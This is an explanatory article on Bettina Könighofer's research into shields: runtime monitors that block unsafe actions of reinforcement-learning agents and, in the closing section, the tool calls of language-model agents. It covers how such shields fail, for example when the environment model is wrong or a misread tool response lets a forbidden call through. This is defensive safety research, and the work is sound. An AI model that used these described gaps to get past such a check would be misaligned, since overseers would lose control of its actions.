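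Shields with lower risk limits led to fewer crashes during training. The two shields that allowed some risk, with limits of 0.03 and 0.05, led to faster learning and a higher reward than the zero-risk shield or no shield. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With either of the shields that allowed some risk, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a limit of 0, it had to fly around them, which lowered its final reward.

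The paper's explanation is that a moderate limit removes the most dangerous routes from the search and leaves most of the useful ones. The best limit therefore depends on the map. In a grid with a short, risk-free route, a zero-risk shield might do just as well.

### Computing the risk on the way

The Pac-Man shields took up to five and a half hours to compute because the software had to analyse every decision the agent might face. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) proposed analysing only the upcoming decisions. Their method suits agents that don't have to decide at every step. For example, a robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing, so the shield can use that time to analyse the decision it will face there.

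When the robot enters a corridor, the software builds a small MDP of the near future. The model covers everything the other robots might do before the robot reaches the crossing, then a fixed number of steps after that. A model checker computes the lowest achievable collision risk for each exit, and the shield blocks the exits that are too risky when the robot arrives. If another robot chooses a route in the meantime, the software can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty.

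The researchers tested this on a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first and loses if it crashes. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second and the slowest took about three seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. That would be too slow for Snake but might be fast enough for a factory where each task takes minutes.

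The shielded agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games, while the agent trained without a shield won 54. But the shield was still active in those 96 games, so the result doesn't show how much the agent itself had learned.

The extended version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), separates the two effects. The researchers trained deep Q-networks with and without a shield, then had each play 1,000 games with the shield on and 1,000 with it off. Some shields also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked action. These shields used a fixed limit on risk, with the safest action as a fallback. The table shows the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent.

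| Training | Games won with the shield off | Games won with the shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, limit 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, limit 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, limit 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

All the agents played about equally well with the shield on, but the agent that had trained without one did best when it was off. The penalties helped the other agents, but not enough to match it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early, for actions that might lead to a crash several steps later, which made it harder to tell which move was fatal. They conclude that a shield used in training must stay on afterwards.

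Online shielding has no upper bound on its computing time. The agent may reach a crossing before the shield has finished, so the method is suitable only where waiting is safe. It also fails if the agent has to decide at every step, because there is no time for the calculation and the model of the near future becomes too large.

### Adapting to traffic

Online shielding recomputes the risks as the situation changes, but it keeps the probabilities in its model fixed. Pranger, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues also update these probabilities in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020). Their example is a shield for a single junction that can overrule the traffic-light controller's choice of which direction gets green.

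Unlike the other shields, this one is designed to improve performance. It incurs one penalty for an imbalance between the queues in the two directions and another each time it overrules the controller, and it minimises the long-run average of the two. It guarantees that no other strategy has a lower average penalty in the current model, but it doesn't guarantee that cars won't collide. If the model is wrong, the strategy may not be the best one for the real junction.

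The model's state is the number of cars waiting in each of the four directions and the controller's current command. For every state and action, the software keeps a weight for each possible next state, and the estimated probability of a next state is its share of the total weight. After each observation, the software multiplies all the weights by a factor λ below 1 and adds 1 to the weight of the state that occurred. Old observations therefore gradually lose influence. In the paper's example, λ is 0.9 and there are 162 possible next states, all with weight 1. One observation raises the observed state's estimated probability from 1/162 (about 0.006) to 1.9/146.8 (about 0.013).

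The queues could in principle grow without limit, so the model treats all queues above a cut-off as equally long. The cut-off starts at three cars and rises when longer queues appear. Every 500 seconds, the software computes a new shield from the updated model. The computation is fast enough because the model also describes the controller with probabilities. An earlier method treated the controller as an opponent and took 632 seconds with a cut-off of nine cars, whereas the new one took 0.16 seconds.

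Pranger and colleagues ran three scenarios in SUMO, a traffic simulator:

- At a single crossing, the controller switched every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, 65% of all cars began arriving on one road. The shields cut the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. When overruling the controller cost more, the shield started to intervene later, but eventually it performed just as well.
- In a part of Helsinki's road network, a blocked highway sent cars onto smaller roads. Shields at six junctions again reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude.
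- A shield that counted only the waiting time of buses gave them priority, and the other traffic had to wait longer.

The controllers in the first two scenarios were designed for normal traffic and couldn't adapt, so the comparison favours the shields. The paper leaves tests with deep reinforcement learning for future work.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that estimates each risk as a range, which narrows as the agent gathers data. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Too much caution can keep the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range.

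### Tempest and tempestpy

Tempest, a program that Könighofer and three colleagues at TU Graz published in 2021, computes shields for probabilistic environments. It builds on the probabilistic model checker Storm. The user supplies a safety property, a risk threshold and a model of the environment written in the PRISM language. Tempest returns a lookup table that the shield consults while the agent runs. Users had to parse this table and write code to connect it to their learning software. Tempest was also awkward to install, and *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) recommends running it in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run.

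Pranger and Könighofer released tempestpy in 2026 to remove this obstacle. It is a library for Python, the language of most reinforcement learning software, and works with Gymnasium, a standard interface between agents and simulated environments. The user provides the PRISM model and a query such as `Pmin=? [F<=15 "unsafe"]`, which specifies the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The library computes the risk of every action once, before training. A wrapper around the environment then applies the shield at each step, as a pre-shield or a post-shield.

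The user also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. For a coarse model, this may mean rounding continuous measurements. Tempestpy can also handle games with several players, in which the shield protects some players against the worst that the others could do.

To help with the modelling, Pranger and Könighofer added MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and moving opponents. The software generates the PRISM model for these worlds automatically. In one world, where the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 led to high rewards early in training and only a few falls into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In another world, with a patrolling opponent, an agent shielded with a threshold of zero soon learned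 to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the chosen threshold. In their definition, they judge each action on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, as in the 2025 article. With a threshold above zero, the risks can therefore add up over a run, as they do in the chain.

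Tempest also stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small environments. Planned extensions include more compact representations and automatic generation of models for robotics simulators. Someone still has to write the model by hand for any environment that lacks an automatic translator.

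## When the safety model is missing or wrong

A shield's guarantees all depend on its environment model, as Könighofer and colleagues stress in their 2025 article. If the model omits a hazard or wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield won't protect the agent from that danger. A shield can ensure that a drone never enters a state marked "collision", but not that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

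The article also describes limits that remain when the model is right:

- Shields can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. According to Baustädter, even the small obstacle course in one of Könighofer's drone videos has billions.
- The standard method assumes that the shield knows the exact state. When it sees only part of the state, computing the best behaviour is hard or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. A cautious shield may still be possible if it allows only some of the safe actions.
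- Position and speed vary continuously, which makes shields harder to compute. One solution is to divide the values into finitely many cells.
- Most verification problems are undecidable for several agents that act separately, although researchers have built shields for some of these systems.
- A shield can stop a drone from draining its battery before it arrives, but it can ensure the liveness property that the drone does arrive only under further assumptions. One such assumption is that the agent keeps trying random actions and so eventually finds the destination.

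A wrong model is harder to deal with than a missing one, because the computation can still produce a shield that looks as rigorous as any other. In *Trusted Reinforcement Learning*, a talk in Paris, Könighofer (2023) concluded that formal methods are great for learned systems "if you have a nice model".

### Learning the model from experience

If no model exists, the agent's own experience can supply one. The adaptive traffic shields updated the probabilities in a model whose states were already known. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Martin Tappler, Könighofer and four colleagues start without knowing the states either. Their first model has a single state, and the first shield allows every action. They then repeat three steps:

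1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes with the current shield, while the software records its observations and actions.
2. The software removes everything irrelevant to safety from the records and learns an MDP from all the data collected so far.
3. Tempest computes a new shield from this MDP, and the agent resumes training.

In the second step, an algorithm called IOAlergia arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, where sequences that begin the same way share a branch. It counts how often each branch occurred and merges two points if a statistical test finds no difference in what followed them. The merged points become the states of the MDP, and the counts give its probabilities.

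The records contain no information about the effects of untried actions. During training, the software treats such actions as leaving the agent's safety unchanged, because otherwise the agent would never explore. For the final shield, the paper recommends assuming that every untried action violates the safety property.

The researchers tested the method on 24 grid worlds with pits and slippery tiles (three layouts in eight sizes each). The agent observed its coordinates, while the shield's model used only the type of terrain and the positions of adjacent pits. The shield looked two steps ahead and allowed an action if its chance of avoiding the pits was at least 95% of the best action's chance.

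In the zigzag layout, where the direct route passes close to the pits, the shield made almost no difference in the three smallest worlds. In the next size up, the shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest worlds, the unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. The results were similar in a layout with walls. In its largest version, the shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 runs after about 18,000 episodes, but the unshielded agents still had not done so after 30,000.

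In the third layout, which offered slippery shortcuts, the shield had hardly any effect at any grid size. The pits lay further from the best routes, and the agents learned to avoid them without help. In the wall layout, shielding helped only when the learned model had fewer states than the grid had tiles. In the largest zigzag world, the number of falls varied widely between runs at the end of training. The authors suspect that some of the learned models had missed information relevant to safety.

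The shield enforces its risk limit only in the learned model, so it guarantees nothing about the real environment while that model is inaccurate. The learned model is certain to approach the true one only as the data grows without limit. The agent also has to fall into some pits before the model can include them, so the method suits simulators and other settings where early accidents do little harm. It still depends on human knowledge, because someone has to decide which observations matter for safety. In these experiments, the observations already included the adjacent pits.

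### Testing a trained agent

Engineers can also test an agent without any model. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022), which Könighofer co-wrote, presents a method that only needs to run the environment repeatedly. The paper applies it to agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros.

A search program first looks for any route through the level. It tries one action after another, and when Mario dies, it backtracks and tries a different action. Once it reaches the goal, it marks the states on the successful route that it had to backtrack to. In these boundary states, Mario can still survive, but a wrong move can make his death unavoidable. One example is the last moment when he can jump over a gap.

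Because the same action can have different outcomes, the program repeats each one. If the rarest outcome has probability p, the number of repetitions needed to observe it with confidence c is:

```
repetitions = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)
```

For an outcome with a probability of 10% and a confidence of 90%, this gives 22 repetitions.

Each test replays the route up to a boundary state and then hands control to the agent. The agent fails if Mario dies within the next 40 steps. Other tests start slightly before or after the boundary state, or first take different combinations of actions near it.

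All the agents failed some tests, even after 80,000 training episodes. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the simple tests, while the agent with the largest set of moves failed about 38%. The tests that started near the boundary states revealed failures that the simple tests had missed. Agents with higher rewards generally failed less often, with a correlation of −0.7. But among the agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest earned the lowest reward, so reward alone is a poor measure of safety. In her Paris talk, Könighofer described how engineers use such failures to repair an agent. They collect examples of correct behaviour near the faulty states, train the agent on them and test it again.

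Search-based testing is now a common way to test learned policies, according to *Gimitest* (2026). It can show that an agent fails, but an agent that passes every test may still fail in situations that were not tested.

When a model is available, tests can add up to a proof. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, with Könighofer as a co-author, rank states by how much the agent's decision there could affect safety. Let safe(s, a) be the highest probability of staying safe that remains after action a in state s. The importance of the state is the difference between its best and worst actions:

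```
importance(s) = max safe(s, a) − min safe(s, a)
```

If one action beside a lava pool leaves a 100% chance of staying safe and another leaves 60%, the importance is 0.4. In the middle of an empty room, every action leaves the same chance, so the importance is 0.

The software checks which actions the agent chooses in the most important states and deletes the alternatives from the model. It then computes two probabilities of staying safe from each state: an optimistic one, where the agent acts as safely as possible in unchecked states, and a pessimistic one, where it acts as dangerously as possible in them. If the pessimistic probability meets the safety requirement, the agent is safe from that state whatever it does in the unchecked ones. If even the optimistic probability falls short, the agent is unsafe from that state. The software updates the ranking and continues until the two probabilities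 are nearly equal or it has used up its testing budget.

On a lava grid with 196 states, the method had to check only 33 of the agent's decisions to classify 145 states as safe and the other 51 as unsafe. When it picked states at random instead, it had to check almost all of them. A drone task had 25,517 states and five levels of wind disturbance, with a separate control policy for each level. The designers had built these policies to be safe, but the method found that the policies for the two highest levels behaved unsafely in 15 and 775 states, respectively, where safe behaviour was possible.

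For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested only 20% of each group. If any tested state failed, they marked the whole group as unsafe. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. However, a group that passes may contain an untested unsafe state, so the result is no longer a proof.

Even the full method proves safety only in the model. The Mario tests run in the game itself, so the failures they find are real even if the model of the game is wrong. Tests in the real environment can therefore expose errors in the model a proof depends on.

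### Making the shield readable

People can check a shield more easily if they understand its decisions, but a shield is usually a large table of states and allowed actions. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper with Könighofer as the last author, replace the table with explanations at three levels. In their example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and a user asks why the car may not keep its speed:

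1. A decision tree, which is a sequence of simple yes-or-no conditions, classifies the situation. It is "critical", meaning that only some actions are safe, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows. Only braking is safe because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. A third tree shows what could happen after the forbidden action. The car would move to position 5, and from there even braking would end in a crash within two steps.

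If the shield tolerates some risk, the third tree collects the most likely paths to an accident until their total probability exceeds the limit. In a frozen-lake example with a limit of 7.5%, the paths that began with a forbidden step north had a total probability of 8%.

The table compares the number of entries in the shield's lookup table with the number of nodes in the trees. The highway shields keep a car at a safe distance from other vehicles, and the taxiing shields keep an aircraft near the centreline.

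| Task | Lookup table | Single decision tree | First-level tree | Second-level tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
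| Aircraft taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a decision tree at all. Splitting the explanation into levels helps most when the car can change its speed. The first-level trees classify every state in the model correctly, so their small size doesn't come from leaving out exceptions. However, the user may have to supply useful concepts, such as the distance to the nearest hole.

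Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the size of the trees and left a user study to future work. Nobody has yet shown that people understand the trees or make better decisions with them, and the same is true of the earlier explanations for drone operators. The trees also explain only the shield's decisions, not why the agent prefers one safe action to another. Könighofer told Baustädter in April 2026 that her group was integrating the shield with a large language model so that users could easily get explanations of the shield's decisions.

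### Könighofer's view of verification

Könighofer wants to combine symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and can provide mathematical guarantees, with sub-symbolic AI, which learns from data. In Baustädter's article, this combination is called "bilateral AI", and a large Austrian research initiative, BilAI, is devoted to it. In shielding, only the shield needs a proof. Könighofer works on safety, meaning that a system does what it should, and leaves protection against attackers to security researchers.

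*Automata Learning meets Shielding*, a paper from Könighofer's own group, notes that shielding requires a complete and accurate model of the environment, and that such a model is rarely available. This is the main objection to her argument that the guarantees of shielding justify using learned controllers in safety-critical applications. A proof can't establish that the model matches the world, so this has to be checked with measurements and tests, which can miss the rare events that the proof was supposed to cover.

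The best reply is that the model has to allow for every danger but doesn't have to predict the environment precisely. The water-tank shield, for example, needed only an upper limit on the outflow. Könighofer and colleagues also point out that a model can leave out features irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination. Engineers then have to justify a few physical limits, which is much easier than predicting what a neural network will do.

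This reply works well for a water tank or a fenced-off warehouse, where the dangers are few and well understood. It is weaker for urban driving, one of the applications Könighofer hopes to reach. A model that allowed for everything pedestrians and other drivers might do could leave the car with no safe action except to stay parked. A less cautious model might omit the event that causes an accident. Neither model would correct a camera's mistake. The 2025 article describes existing work on robots and autonomous driving as first steps.

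Könighofer is still working on this problem. In the abstract of her July 2026 lecture, she first assumes that an accurate world model is available, then turns to the requirements for such models and recent progress in learning them.

### Language-model agents and wider AI risks

None of the five publications listed on Könighofer's profile is about shielding language-model agents, but researchers elsewhere have begun to do this. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) shield agents that use software tools to carry out office procedures, and their paper, *MENTOR*, cites her group's 2022 survey. In their example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance before booking, may not book flights for distances under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left.

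Language models translate the company's manual into temporal logic and rules about details such as the booking class. As with other shields, the software then solves a game to find which tool calls to block. It also suggests calls that would advance the task, because an agent that is only blocked may keep repeating the same forbidden call. The agent can't end the session until it has met its obligations, such as making the booking. In tests across eight domains, small open-weight models with the shield followed the procedures better than unshielded proprietary models.

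An office procedure is easier to model than a street because the agent acts only through a known set of tools. But the translation of the manual can be wrong. Anand and colleagues test the translation on example runs and acknowledge that these tests don't prove it captures every requirement. A language model also interprets the task and the tools' responses while the agent works. If it misinterprets either, the shield may allow a forbidden call, much as a drone's shield may fail when the vision system misclassifies an object.

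Könighofer says nothing about catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation in her profile, the 2026 interview or her lecture abstract. The 2025 article cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 framework for AI systems with safety guarantees, but only to support the point that reinforcement learning alone provides no such guarantees.
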